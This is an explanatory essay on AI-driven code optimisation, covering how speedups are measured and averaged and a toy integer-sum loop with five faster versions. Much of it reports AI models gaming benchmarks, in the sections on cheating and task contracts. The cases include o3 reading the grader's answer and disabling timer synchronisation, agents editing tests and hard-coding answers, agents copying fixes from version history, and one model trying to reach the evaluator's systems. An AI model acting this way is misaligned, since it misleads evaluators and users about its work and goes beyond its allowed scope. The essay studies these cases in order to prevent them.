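# Code speedups made by AI: telling a legitimate optimisation from a benchmark exploit

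## How automated code optimisation works and how a speedup is measured

Automated code optimisation means using software to rewrite a program so that it does the same work in less time. Compilers, the tools that translate source code into machine instructions, have done a limited form of this for decades. Large language models now do it with much more freedom. They read the source code and may change the algorithm, data structures, libraries or build settings. People apply these models to scientific simulations, widely used software libraries, and kernels, which are small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics processor (GPU).

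*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 coding agents on 32 programs from scientific computing and supercomputing competitions. A coding agent is a language model together with the software that lets it edit files and run commands. The average speedup across the programs ranged from 1.76 times for the weakest agent to 3.94 times for the strongest.

### The loop

An agent starts with a working program, a description of what the program must compute, and a command that tests it. Before changing anything, it helps to find out where the program spends its time. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes a system that does this with a profiler, a tool that samples the running program and reports which functions take up most of the time. The model then proposes an edit, and a program called the harness runs the edited code, checks its output and times it. Some papers instead use "harness"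 to mean the software around the model.

In Accelerate Bench, the harness rebuilds the edited program, runs it on a few inputs, and reports whether the output was right, how long the run took and, for most tasks, the speedup so far. If a step fails, the harness reports which one. The agent cannot read the checking code. If the new version is correct and faster, the agent usually keeps it and builds on it. Otherwise, it can restore an earlier version and try something else. This cycle continues for up to eight hours. Then a second, private harness rebuilds the final version and times it on held-out inputs, which the agent could not see or time while it worked.

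Not every pass through the loop improves the code. Liu and colleagues compared 70 pairs of successive correct versions. The later version was faster in 36 pairs, but set a new best for its run in only 26. In one run, an agent tuned a matrix routine in HPL, a program that solves large systems of linear equations, and then discovered that the executable had not changed because the application called a different routine. *PerfAgent* lists the more common failures: agents miss the real bottleneck, stop at the first version that passes, or test too little to notice what they have broken.

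Some systems keep a population of programs instead of a single current best. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A human programmer supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator. The system then draws earlier programs from a database, uses language models to modify them, compiles and scores the results, and returns only the top-ranked correct ones to the database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as deterministic code that runs a program and assigns it a number.

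The loop selects changes using only that number, so it keeps any change that raises it, whether or not anybody wanted the change. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises a measured score in a way that goes against the purpose of the measure. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a search that tries enough edits and keeps whatever scores well can find such a change by chance. The evaluator therefore needs as much protection as the program. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing each candidate with a frozen parent version under the same conditions, and testing any change to the evaluator itself on a separate suite.

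### Five parts of a test

Any test of a faster program uses starting code, a correctness check, a timer, a workload and a baseline. Each can be wrong by mistake, and an optimising system can exploit each one.

The starting code determines how much room there is for improvement. SPEC, a non-profit that has set standard computer benchmarks since 1988, notes in its overview of the CPU 2026 suite that the same source can be compiled in many ways, from no optimisation to heavy customisation. When Liu and colleagues changed only the build and runtime settings of one agent's version of GROMACS, a molecular simulation program, its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times that of the program they had supplied. If the starting code uses slow settings, part of any reported speedup comes from correcting them.

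The correctness check compares the new program's output with answers known to be right, usually within some tolerance, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding slightly. SPEC describes how a program that hits an error halfway through and stops can appear to have finished in half the time. Checking a component on its own may not be enough. Liu and colleagues wrote eight deliberately invalid variants for two of their tasks, and four passed tests of the altered component but then failed the checks on the whole application.

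Whoever measures a speedup has to decide when the clock starts and stops. Accelerate Bench leaves out compilation and one-time set-up, so for GROMACS it times the simulation but not the preparation of the molecular model. Work moved outside the timed period no longer counts towards the score, though the computer still does it. Timings are also noisy. When Liu and colleagues submitted all 32 starting programs unmodified, the measured speedups ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, which is a reason to distrust a gain of one or two per cent based on a single timing. In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran each test ten times as a warm-up when choosing which tests they could time, so that one-off work such as loading libraries would not count.

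The workload is the set of inputs on which the code runs. SPEC warns of a benchmark that runs a loop a billion times and prints nothing. Compilers may skip work that has no effect on the output, so one compiler can look a billion times faster than another. Too small a workload also misleads, because fixed overheads take up most of the measured time, so Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged GPU tasks that had finished in microseconds. A workload with too little variety can lead to code that is faster only on those inputs. *GSO*, by Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), gave agents 102 optimisation tasks from open-source projects, each with one performance test to work from, and found agents writing shortcuts for just the inputs in that test. One such shortcut sped up a date-formatting function only for the default monthly format.

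The baseline is the code or result against which a speedup is measured. It is often the starting code, as in Accelerate Bench, but Shetty and colleagues compare the agent's version with one that an expert developer wrote for the same project. They count a success only if the agent's code is correct and reaches at least 95 per cent of the expert's speed. Suppose the starting code takes 12 seconds, the expert's version 3 and the agent's 4. Someone could accurately report either that the agent made the program three times as fast or that its version runs at 75 per cent of the expert's speed.

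### Speedup, and averages of speedups

Speedup is the running time of the starting code divided by the running time of the new code:

$$S = \frac{T_{\text{start}}}{T_{\text{new}}}$$

Speedup is the old running time divided by the new, so a program that took 10 seconds and now takes 4 has a speedup of 2.5, written 2.5×. A value below 1 is a slowdown. A speedup of S saves 1 − 1/S of the time, so 2× saves half, 10× saves 90 per cent and 100× saves 99 per cent. Phrases like "50 per cent faster" are best avoided, since some writers mean 1.5× and others mean half the time, which is 2×. Some papers invert the ratio. Peng and colleagues, for example, report a "speedup" of 97.53 per cent for GPT 5.6 against the developers' own fixes, on a scale where smaller is better.

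The measured speedup also depends on how much of the program is timed. If a function takes a tenth of the running time and becomes 100 times faster, the whole program speeds up by only about 1.11×, because the other nine tenths take as long as before (Amdahl's law). The same change can therefore be reported as a large speedup for a kernel or a small one for the application that contains it.

The arithmetic mean of several speedups can be misleading. Suppose the new version of one program runs four times as fast as the old version, while the new version of another takes four times as long. The speedups are 4 and 0.25, and their mean is 2.125, so the new versions look more than twice as fast overall. But if the old versions are compared with the new ones instead, the speedups are 0.25 and 4, and the mean is again 2.125. Each set of versions appears to be more than twice as fast as the other,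 which can't be true.

The geometric mean avoids this. It multiplies the n speedups together and takes the nth root:

$$G = \sqrt[n]{S_1 \times S_2 \times \cdots \times S_n}$$

Here the geometric mean is √(4 × 0.25) = 1 in both directions, which means no change overall. *How not to lie with statistics* (1986) argued for using the geometric mean rather than the arithmetic mean for results of this kind, and SPEC uses it for its overall scores. As SPEC explains, this keeps the relative standing of any two machines the same whichever reference machine one divides by. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, says the geometric mean is the right choice when an equal relative change in any of the programs should count equally, however long each program takes.

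That condition does not always hold. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) gives the example of a program that runs for three days and is sped up by 1.05×, and another that runs for three seconds and is sped up by 3×. The geometric mean of the two speedups is about 1.77×, but for someone who has to run both programs, the overall speedup is only about 1.05×. The paper rejects all the usual means for combining speedups across different programs.

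Shetty and colleagues also worry that agents can game the geometric mean. Speedups of 0.1 and 1,000 on two tests give a geometric mean of 10, although one of the tests now runs ten times slower. They use the harmonic mean instead (n divided by the sum of the reciprocals), which is about 0.2 here. However, the result can then depend on the choice of baseline, and Nematallah objects to harmonic means of normalised results for this reason. For a summary across unrelated programs, the geometric mean seems the sounder default, provided that the individual speedups appear next to it. The choice of summary measure can change the ranking. In Accelerate Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest geometric mean (3.94× against 3.83× for Claude Sonnet 5.5), but Sonnet saves more running time on average (67.4 per cent against 59.4).

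### One small loop and five faster versions

A toy program makes the difficulties easier to see. It adds the integers from 1 to n, and keeps the total in a 64-bit integer:

```
int64_t sum(int64_t n) {
    int64_t total = 0;
    for (int64_t i = 1; i <= n; i++)
        total += i;
    return total;
}
```

Suppose a benchmark harness calls a set-up routine, starts the clock, runs a function that sums the integers from 1 to n for n = 10, n = 1,000 and n = 50,000, stops the clock, and compares the results with 55, 500,500 and 1,250,025,000. Here are five ways to get a better score.

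The first replaces the loop with the formula n(n+1)/2. At n = 50,000, this takes three arithmetic operations instead of 50,000 additions, and it gives the right answer for any n as long as the intermediate product fits into 64 bits. This seems like a plain improvement, except perhaps if the loop was written to measure how fast a machine can add.

A second version stores the answers for 10, 1,000 and 50,000 in a table. Lookup tables are ordinary engineering when programmers know the inputs in advance, though this version feels different because the program no longer calculates anything.

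The third moves the loop into the set-up routine, which runs before timing starts, so the timed part only returns the stored totals. The computer still does every addition, and the user waits just as long. But if one set-up served a million later requests, many engineers would make the same change.

A fourth version keeps the loop but shrinks the total to a signed 32-bit integer, which lets many processors add twice as many numbers with one instruction. The largest value such an integer can hold is 2,147,483,647. The sum fits at n = 65,535, where it is 2,147,450,880, but at n = 65,536 it is too large, and the program will typically return a negative number. Every test still passes because none of them uses an n that large.

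In the fifth version, the agent leaves the source code unchanged and switches on a compiler optimisation that someone had forgotten to enable. The program is faster for everyone who uses it, but it is odd to credit the agent with much ingenuity. Some compilers also replace this loop with the formula, so the first and fifth versions can compile to nearly the same machine code.

All five can raise the score, so the score alone is not enough to tell them apart. The same problem arises with full-sized programs. One task in Accelerate Bench derives from HPCG, a supercomputing benchmark that solves a system of equations by repeated approximation. The particular system in the task happens to be solvable directly, much as the sum can be calculated with a formula. Liu and colleagues count finding such structure as part of what the task measures, but an evaluator who cared about the speed of the repeated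 approximation might not.

Anyone judging a reported speedup therefore has to determine whether it is legitimate and, if so, whether it came from a new method, a known method that the original programmers had not applied, or turning on a setting that had been left off.

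## What counts as cheating

Evaluators agree that the most blatant cases are cheating. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast GPU kernel for calculating running totals. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one run in which o3's code searched through the functions that had called it, found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish, so the measured time was almost zero.

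Other cases are harder, partly because different people use "cheating" to mean breaking a rule, spoiling the measurement, going outside the task, or doing something the system knew the user didn't want. How an evaluator treats cheating can change a result a great deal. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, it estimated the length of task the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

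### Breaking a stated rule

On the narrowest view, a system cheats only when it breaks a rule in its instructions. Anthropic has published a code-speed test in which people, with or without AI agents, try to make a program use as few processor cycles (ticks of the processor's clock) as possible. Anthropic reports that every solution below 1,300 cycles it received on the first day was invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. The best result of its own Claude Opus 4.5 at launch was 1,487 cycles. Anthropic recommends telling AI agents not to change the folder that holds the tests.

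A rule like this is easy to enforce because anyone can compare the folder with the original, without guessing what the agent understood or what the evaluator intended. It also protects whoever takes the test, because the evaluator can't invent an objection after seeing the result.

Written rules tend to be too loose in some places and too strict in others. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, describes both faults in CAISI's own instructions. In one test, CAISI had not told models that they couldn't search the internet for the answers to a set of security puzzles. In another, it had forbidden them to look up any further information about a software vulnerability. This ruled out downloading the software's source code, which CAISI thought reasonable and which human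 researchers often do.

A system can also break a rule by losing track of it. In one METR task, models were allowed only a small set of operations but often used others. METR left the task out of its counts because it couldn't tell whether the models had learned to break the rule as a way to score well or had lost track of the instruction.

### Defeating the purpose of the test

CAISI's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a rule. The paper divides cheating into two classes, solution contamination and grader gaming.

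Solution contamination is when a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. In a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software, o3 looked up a later version of a library and read how somebody else had fixed the bug. An agent asked to speed up a library could similarly find a newer release that the maintainers had already made faster.

Grader gaming is when a model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring to get a high score without doing what the task was for. CAISI gives the example of an evaluator who wants a bug fixed but uses a grader that checks only whether the tests pass. In one such task, an assertion (a check inside a program that stops it when something is wrong) was failing when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the assertion and passed. The lookup table in the integer-sum example would also be grader gaming if the user needed sums for other values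 of n.

Successful cheating was rare in most of CAISI's records. Hamin and Edelman found it in 4.8 per cent of runs on an internal cybersecurity benchmark, and in 0.1 to 0.3 per cent for each kind of cheating on two other benchmarks. These are lower bounds, since the search may have missed some cases.

According to CAISI's *Background* to this work, violating the evaluator's intent affects an evaluation's validity regardless of what the model understood. A score raised through a loophole is no longer a guide to how the model will do elsewhere. Comparisons between models also become unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions can score lower than one that doesn't.

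This standard can be hard to apply because other people may not know the evaluator's intent, and the evaluator may not have settled it either. With the HPCG task, for example, two evaluators could give the same instructions and still disagree about whether solving the equations directly is cheating. The standard also lets an evaluator blame a model for a badly written task. CAISI never told models not to look up the puzzle answers, yet it classed doing so as cheating. CAISI argues that the label concerns the measurement, and that a model's willingness to go against the spirit of its instructions is a separate issue. That position is consistent, but "cheating" is an odd word to use when the fault may lie entirely in the test.

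### Stepping outside the task

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts more weight on the action itself. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, a model cheats if it does something outside the task's scope or against the rules in order to reach its goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to allow. AISI's use of the word doesn't necessarily imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

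This definition also suits deployed systems, where an unauthorised action can do harm even if nobody is scoring the work. AISI once misconfigured a test, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert but did no damage. There was no false pass to correct in the scores, but few evaluators would want to overlook the attempt.

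AISI's automated monitor detected that every model in the analysis tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The tasks involved hacking into simulated systems, so these rates may not carry over to code optimisation. METR now uses a similar definition, which covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task disallows. It adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so any such rate depends partly on the test.

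Scope is fairly easy to define for a computer network but harder for a program. Competent programmers would disagree about whether an agent asked to speed up a function may change the compiler settings, replace a library, or store results between calls. An agent can also edit only the file it is allowed to edit, but fill it with the answers to the tests. Unless the instructions forbid this, it is unclear whether the agent has gone outside the task's scope.

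### Knowing that the user would object

The word "cheating" usually implies that the cheater knows they are doing it. METR's 2025 post gives the best-known evidence that a language model can know this too. After o3 had produced a plan to exploit one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time.

Clearer instructions should help if a model exploits a test because it misunderstood them, but they may not if it understood them and went ahead anyway. METR tried different wordings on a task called Optimize LLM Foundry, in which the agent has to speed up a script that trains a language model. With the original instructions, o3 began with a plan to exploit the test in 80 per cent of 20 runs. METR then tested four additions to the prompt. "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 per cent, asking o3 to use only methods that the designer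 probably intended gave 95 per cent, and the other two each gave 70 per cent. With only 20 runs for each wording, chance could account for much of the variation, but o3 began most runs with a plan to exploit the test whatever the wording.

In December 2025, a participant in a course run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, repeated the experiment on the same task. The participant ran o3 ten times, and GPT-5, acting as the judge, classed all ten runs as violations. Telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the finished model made no difference, but warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the violations to three out of ten. The samples are small and there was only one judge, but the results agree with METR's on how often o3 exploits this task. They don't show what o3 knew, because the participant didn't repeat METR's question and the judge assessed only whether each run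 had done the intended work.

It is hard to establish whether a model knew it was cheating. METR reports that on some other tasks o3 reliably said that its exploits were in line with the user's intentions. In AISI's tests, models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time, and often described it as allowed. Even if a model consistently says that its exploit went against the user's intentions, this shows only that it can recognise the conflict when asked, and it may not have considered the conflict while writing the code. The model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether it knew, but AISI found that models often didn't mention the cheating there.

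Models newer than o3 behave similarly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring. The eight test settings included tasks without coding. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

### Three judgements in one word

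Much of the disagreement goes away if one asks separately whether the measurement is valid, whether the system behaved badly, and whether the code is worth having.

The five faster versions of the integer sum show how the answers can differ. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well an agent can improve source code. The evaluator tells the agent to make the function faster for every n up to a million, and to change only the source code, including the set-up routine.

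| Version | Valid measurement? | Bad behaviour? | Code worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Yes | No | Yes |
| Table of three answers | No, it handles only the tested inputs | Yes, it ignores the instruction to handle every n | No |
| Loop moved into set-up | No, the timer misses the work | Depends on what the agent knew about the timer | If one set-up serves many requests |
| 32-bit total | No, it fails from n = 65,536 | Perhaps only carelessness | No |
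| Compiler setting | No, the gain did not come from better source code | Yes, it breaks the source-only rule | Yes |

If the evaluator labelled the compiler setting "cheating", a company might reject an easy improvement. The answers also depend on the purpose of the test. If the evaluator had written the loop to measure how fast a machine can add, replacing it with the formula would have invalidated the measurement, even though the agent had done nothing wrong and the new code was better.

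A model can try to cheat without affecting its score. CAISI found several models trying to edit the tests in its bug-fixing benchmark. The scoring system restores the original tests before grading, so the edits had no effect, and anyone who looked only at the scores would have missed them.

A benchmark result can also be invalid without the model having misbehaved, or at least a developer can argue so. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. An answer taken from the key is not evidence of skill at web research. Anthropic considered this a warning sign but not an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model to act as its developers intend. Anthropic has an interest in that verdict, and readers can reject it without changing their view of the score.

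A benchmark exploit is a change that raises the score without speeding up the work that the evaluator meant to measure. The term describes only the effect on the measurement and doesn't imply blame, so the 32-bit total is a benchmark exploit even if the agent chose it by mistake.

### "The score was the goal"

People sometimes defend an exploit on the grounds that the agent did what the evaluator asked. The training-script task offers a real example. Its instructions, which BlueDot's post reprints, base the score on the number of seconds the script takes. A run is valid only if the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are close enough to those of a reference model. In one run, o3 wrote "Real training is unnecessary for scoring" and went on to skip the slow steps. The defence would go like this:

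1. The evaluator asked for the best possible score.
2. An agent with a stated goal may use any means that the rules don't forbid.
3. No rule forbade skipping the training.
4. Therefore the agent was allowed to skip it.

The argument is valid, but two of its premises are false here. The instructions begin by asking for a faster script "while maintaining the exact same behavior", so the score measured progress towards a goal that the evaluator had stated separately. They also require the script to read a data file with unknown contents and produce trained weights, and a script that copies finished weights would fail on new data. o3 kept exploiting the task after the BlueDot participant added the sentence against copying, so a gap in the rules can't be the whole explanation.

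The defence is stronger when the instructions are only "get the highest score you can". Then the first and third premises hold, and the argument depends on the second. The usual reply is that the score is meant to measure something the evaluator wants. People time a program because they expect a shorter time to mean less waiting or a smaller computing bill. If the measured time falls but users wait as long as before, the evaluator has not got what they wanted. A capable agent can usually work that out, just as an employee who earns a bonus for every bug fixed knows not to add bugs in order to fix them.

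The running time of a script that skips training doesn't measure how fast the training runs, even if the evaluator allowed any method. The agent may be excused in some cases, though, if it saw the task as a game in which finding loopholes is part of the fun. METR accepts that models may see its tasks this way, especially in cybersecurity, where the instructions already expect them to hack. In the BlueDot runs, o3 referred to a "scoreboard" and an "autograder".

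### When the evaluator is only surprised

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and call a solution cheating because they didn't expect it. By that standard, every original idea would be cheating. An evaluator who expects a 2× speedup and sees 50× has good reason to look at the code, but the size of the speedup alone doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. METR notes that telling a clever optimisation from a brittle hack often takes specialist knowledge, even when a program does the scoring.

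CAISI used AI reviewers to search its records for cheating, and at first it wanted them to flag too much rather than too little. One way to achieve this was to have them flag any successful solution that differed from the expected one. This is a sensible first filter if people check the results, but it would not work as a definition of cheating in code optimisation, because it would cover any method the evaluator hadn't thought of.

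Sometimes the test is wrong. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built a benchmark for reward hacking from 154 programming problems and found nine in which the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. One problem asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions. For the input 1, a vast number of pairs qualified, but the test accepted only (20250126, 1). OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, hard-coded test answers in four of the nine faulty problems and in one of the 145 sound ones. An agent that hard-codes that pair is fitting its code to the test, but it is also giving a correct answer, and the only one the test accepts. Gabor and colleagues report the faulty problems separately, which seems right. In a few other benchmarks, the correct answer to a task is the same for every input, so code that returns a constant is correct.

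Gabor and colleagues also describe a grey area of partial solutions. One program tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for all larger ones, on the guess that 0 was usually right. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, produced partial solutions of this general kind for 20.7 per cent of the sound problems and hard-coded answers for 2.1 per cent. The cheating rate for the same runs could therefore be reported as 2 per cent or 23 per cent, depending on whether partial solutions count. Gabor and colleagues class them as undesirable but not as reward hacking, since the agent may have been doing its best. Programmers often use approximations but normally tell the user, so whether a partial solution counts as cheating when the goal is fast code depends a good deal on whether the agent admits its limits.

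One safeguard is to make anyone who alleges cheating name a specific task requirement that the new code fails to meet, or a rule that the agent broke. For example, the code might return a wrong answer for a permitted input or do work that the timer doesn't measure. Nobody could name either kind of violation for the integer-sum formula. An evaluator who wanted a faster loop can discard the result and rewrite the task, but has no grounds for calling the formula a cheat.

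### Which standard to use

Stated rules are the best basis for disqualifying entrants from a contest or hiring test, because the entrants could have known them in advance. AISI's standard is more useful for deciding how much access to give an agent on a company's machines, and in that decision failed attempts should count as much as successful ones. A developer who wants to know whether clearer instructions will solve the problem needs evidence of what the model understood beyond the model's own account.

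Someone who just wants faster software needs to know whether the code gives the right answers and runs faster on their own inputs. They don't need to settle what counts as cheating before using it. An agent's bad behaviour is a reason to read its code more carefully, but the code is still useful if it is correct and faster.

CAISI's standard seems the best of the four for a speedup that somebody intends to publish or compare with others. Readers want to know whether the work now takes less time, which doesn't depend on the agent's state of mind. But the evaluator should write down the purpose before the run. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the agent violated the original intention or a preference the evaluator formed after seeing the result.

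## Writing the rules before the run

A task contract is a statement, written before the run, of what the new code must preserve, what the agent may change and what resources it may use. Eight items cover most disputes about faster code, and each usually needs only a sentence or two.

### What the new code must preserve

The rules should first say which outputs and side effects a program must keep. A side effect is anything a program does besides returning its answer, such as writing a log. An evaluator can require all of these to stay the same, or only those that users rely on. Keeping everything is safer, because someone may depend on an output that the evaluator has forgotten. But old programs often do things that nobody needs any more, and dropping them is an easy way to save time. If the rules don't cover logging and an agent removes it, people will disagree about whether the agent made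 a sensible clean-up or broke the program. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which gives the rules of a public leaderboard for Anthropic's code-speed test, requires entries to produce the output values, for example, but makes the output indices optional.

The contract should also give the range of inputs. A wide range protects people who use the code later, while a narrow one allows specialisation, which means making code fast for a smaller, declared set of inputs. With the integer sum, for example, the original loop never runs when n = −3 and the function returns 0, but the formula n(n+1)/2 gives 3. The formula is therefore a correct replacement only if the contract excludes negative inputs. Paradigm fixes the size of the problem, so entrants can tailor their code to that size. They can't tailor it to particular numbers, because Paradigm runs each entry on nine fresh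 sets of random inputs and records the slowest result.

For whole numbers, the evaluator can require identical answers. Calculations with fractions need a numerical tolerance, the largest error the evaluator will accept. A tight tolerance may rule out harmless changes, such as splitting a long sum between processor cores, while a loose one may let an agent save time by calculating less accurately. The contract should also specify whether the agent may use a less precise number format, such as 16 bits per number instead of 32. Otherwise an agent may halve the precision, stay within the tolerance and reasonably claim a 2× speedup, while the evaluator reasonably objects that the new code does an easier calculation.

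### What the agent may change and use

An agent that may edit the whole project can change the build settings or the data layout, as an engineer would. An agent limited to one file will miss some of these gains, but it is much easier to check that it kept to the rule. In both cases, the tests and the timer should be off limits, because otherwise it may be unclear whether a changed test was a repair. On the first day of Anthropic's optimisation challenge, every entry below 1,300 cycles relied on altered tests. Anthropic now asks entrants to run a command that compares the tests folder with the original and should print nothing if the two match.

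Anthropic (2026) gives an example of this. The test runs on a simulated processor whose code can handle several cores, but Anthropic has deliberately set the number to one. A model notices the feature, spreads the work over several cores and gets no speedup. It then treats the setting as a bug and raises the number. In an earlier version of the test, using several cores was the warm-up exercise for job candidates. Hume writes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that he removed it because Claude had already solved that part and it was no longer very informative. So an idea that could earn a candidate credit under the old rules could invalidate an entry under the new ones.

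A result below 1,300 cycles is not proof of cheating, though. Paradigm's leaderboard now lists a run of 999 cycles by Claude Fable 5, with a warning that others may not be able to reproduce it.

Rules about libraries matter most when an agent could call existing code instead of writing its own. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab saw this in KernelBench, its test of how well models write GPU kernels. Some models called PyTorch, a machine-learning library, or cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines, instead of writing a kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. The answers were right, so the code passed the correctness check, but the lab lists such calls as reward hacking because they avoid the challenge.

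At most companies, a programmer who replaced a slow matrix routine with cuBLAS would be doing good work, because specialists have tuned the library and Nvidia maintains it. But a library call doesn't show whether the model can write a kernel, so it falls outside the task. A rule that names the forbidden libraries would make this clear. The lab also describes models that write a CUDA kernel and then never call it. That is harder to excuse, because the unused kernel makes the entry appear to run a kernel the model wrote.

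For a similar reason, the contract should specify the machine and the number of cores. Running a program on eight cores can shorten the wait without reducing the total computing work. That helps someone who wants an answer sooner, but it doesn't save money for someone who pays by the core-hour. Without this rule, the two can disagree about the speedup even when both their figures are correct.

Caching means storing results for reuse, and precomputation means computing them before they are requested. Both save time when a program often gets the same request, but they can also move work to where the timer doesn't count it. The contract should say what the program may prepare in advance and whether that preparation counts towards the score. On Paradigm's leaderboard, an entrant's code runs once to generate instructions for the simulated processor, and only the cycles spent executing those instructions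 count. Every entrant knows this, so nobody can complain about an entry that does a lot of work beforehand. Without such a rule, the agent's defender and the evaluator will disagree about whether a faster response counts as a speedup when the total amount of computation hasn't fallen.

The last of these items covers the internet, version history and test data. Access to them makes a test more like ordinary work, where programmers often look things up, but it may also let the agent find the answer. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a case at Poolside, a company that builds coding models. Over one weekend, a version of its Laguna M.1 model that was still in training jumped to about 64 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real bugs. That score would have topped the leaderboard, but there was no similar jump on other benchmarks.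 The task folders still held each project's version history, including changes its developers had made after the bug, and the agent had searched that history for the fix and read it.

After Poolside removed the later history, agents looked for the fixes on GitHub, which hosts the projects. When Poolside blocked GitHub, the agents tried web archives and package registries. Poolside couldn't cut off the internet entirely, because many tasks need it and customers want agents that can search the web. Adams and colleagues also found a case they were unwilling to call cheating outright. An agent working on an image-rendering task searched for similar solved problems and found the program that had inspired the task on one author's website. The task wasn't a direct copy of that program, and programmers look up related work every day. A contract could permit documentation and related work but forbid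 searching for a solution to this task or a later version of this project.

When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to train a forecasting model, it used the grader's test set as training data. A model trained this way can score well because it was trained on the answers (a form of solution contamination), so its score is weak evidence of how it would do on new data. Keeping test data out of training is such a basic convention in machine learning that the lack of a written rule would be a poor excuse. The convention is weaker for code speed, because engineers often tune a program on the same inputs they use to time it. The contract should therefore have a separate sentence specifying which inputs the agent may tune on.

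### The purpose in one sentence

No list of rules covers everything, so the contract should also state the purpose of the test. Otherwise, each side will choose the purpose that suits it. The cuBLAS call fails if the purpose is to find out whether the model can write a fast matrix kernel, but passes if the purpose is to reduce the monthly GPU bill. A narrow purpose makes verdicts easier to predict but leaves less room for ideas the evaluator hasn't had.

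Sometimes a solution fits the stated purpose and the evaluator still doesn't want it. Hume designed a new hiring problem about transposing data, which means swapping its rows and columns, on a simulated chip. Claude Opus 4.5 transposed the whole computation instead and rewrote the program to match. Hume hadn't thought of this and considered it a great optimisation. But it wouldn't have worked in the real case the problem was based on, so he changed the problem to rule it out. It seems right to accept a surprising solution under the old rules and apply the new rule only to later runs.

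### A contract for the integer sum

Here is a full contract for the function that adds the integers from 1 to n:

1. Outputs: for every permitted n, the function returns the same integer as the starting code. It prints nothing and writes no files.
2. Inputs: n is any whole number from 1 to 1,000,000. The evaluator will test values that the agent hasn't seen. Behaviour outside this range may change.
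3. Tolerance: none. Every answer must be exact.
4. Files: the agent may edit the source file, including the set-up routine. It may not edit the tests, the timer or the compiler settings.
5. Resources: the program may use the standard C library, one core of the test machine and 16 megabytes of memory.
6. Caching: the program may calculate and store results during set-up. The timer covers one set-up and 1,000 calls with random permitted values of n. The source file may not contain ready-made answers.
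7. Information: the agent may use any method it knows. It may not search the internet, read earlier versions of the program or read the test files.
8. Purpose: to find out how much faster an agent can make this function by improving its source code. The agent must report any change that it thinks might break a rule.

The formula passes. The table of three answers breaks rules 1 and 6, and the 32-bit total breaks rule 1 once n reaches 65,536. Turning on the compiler optimisation breaks rule 4, though the evaluator would be wise to turn it on afterwards.

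Moving the loop into the set-up routine is now a legitimate optimisation. The agent no longer knows which values of n to expect, so it would have to store the running total for every n up to a million. That takes about a million additions and 8 megabytes, while the original loop needs about 500 million additions for 1,000 random calls. The timer now covers the set-up, so the measured time includes the million additions.

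### How much stating the rules helps

Adams and colleagues added an instruction to the SWE-Bench Pro prompts not to use online solutions or copy from other parts of the project's history. In early tests on a version of the model that was especially prone to this, cheating fell measurably but didn't stop, though they give no figure for the drop. They think the instruction is still worth including, because cheating can't then be attributed to vague instructions, and Poolside can fairly penalise the agent for it.

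In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on 22 models with 23 computer-security puzzles. With no rule against cheating, models tried to cheat on 33.0 per cent of tasks. A plain instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the answer, reduced this to 18.6 per cent. A longer version that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure cut it to 8.5 per cent. The number of honest solutions rose from 132 with no rule to 174 with the longer version.

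With no rule in place, models were free to search the web, but Kouremetis and colleagues still counted searching for a solution as cheating. Part of the first drop may therefore come from models no longer doing something that had reasonably seemed allowed. The longest version added both a list and a threat, so it is unclear which had more effect. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, cheated more often under the plain instruction (69.6 per cent of tasks, up from 30.4) but not at all under the longest one.

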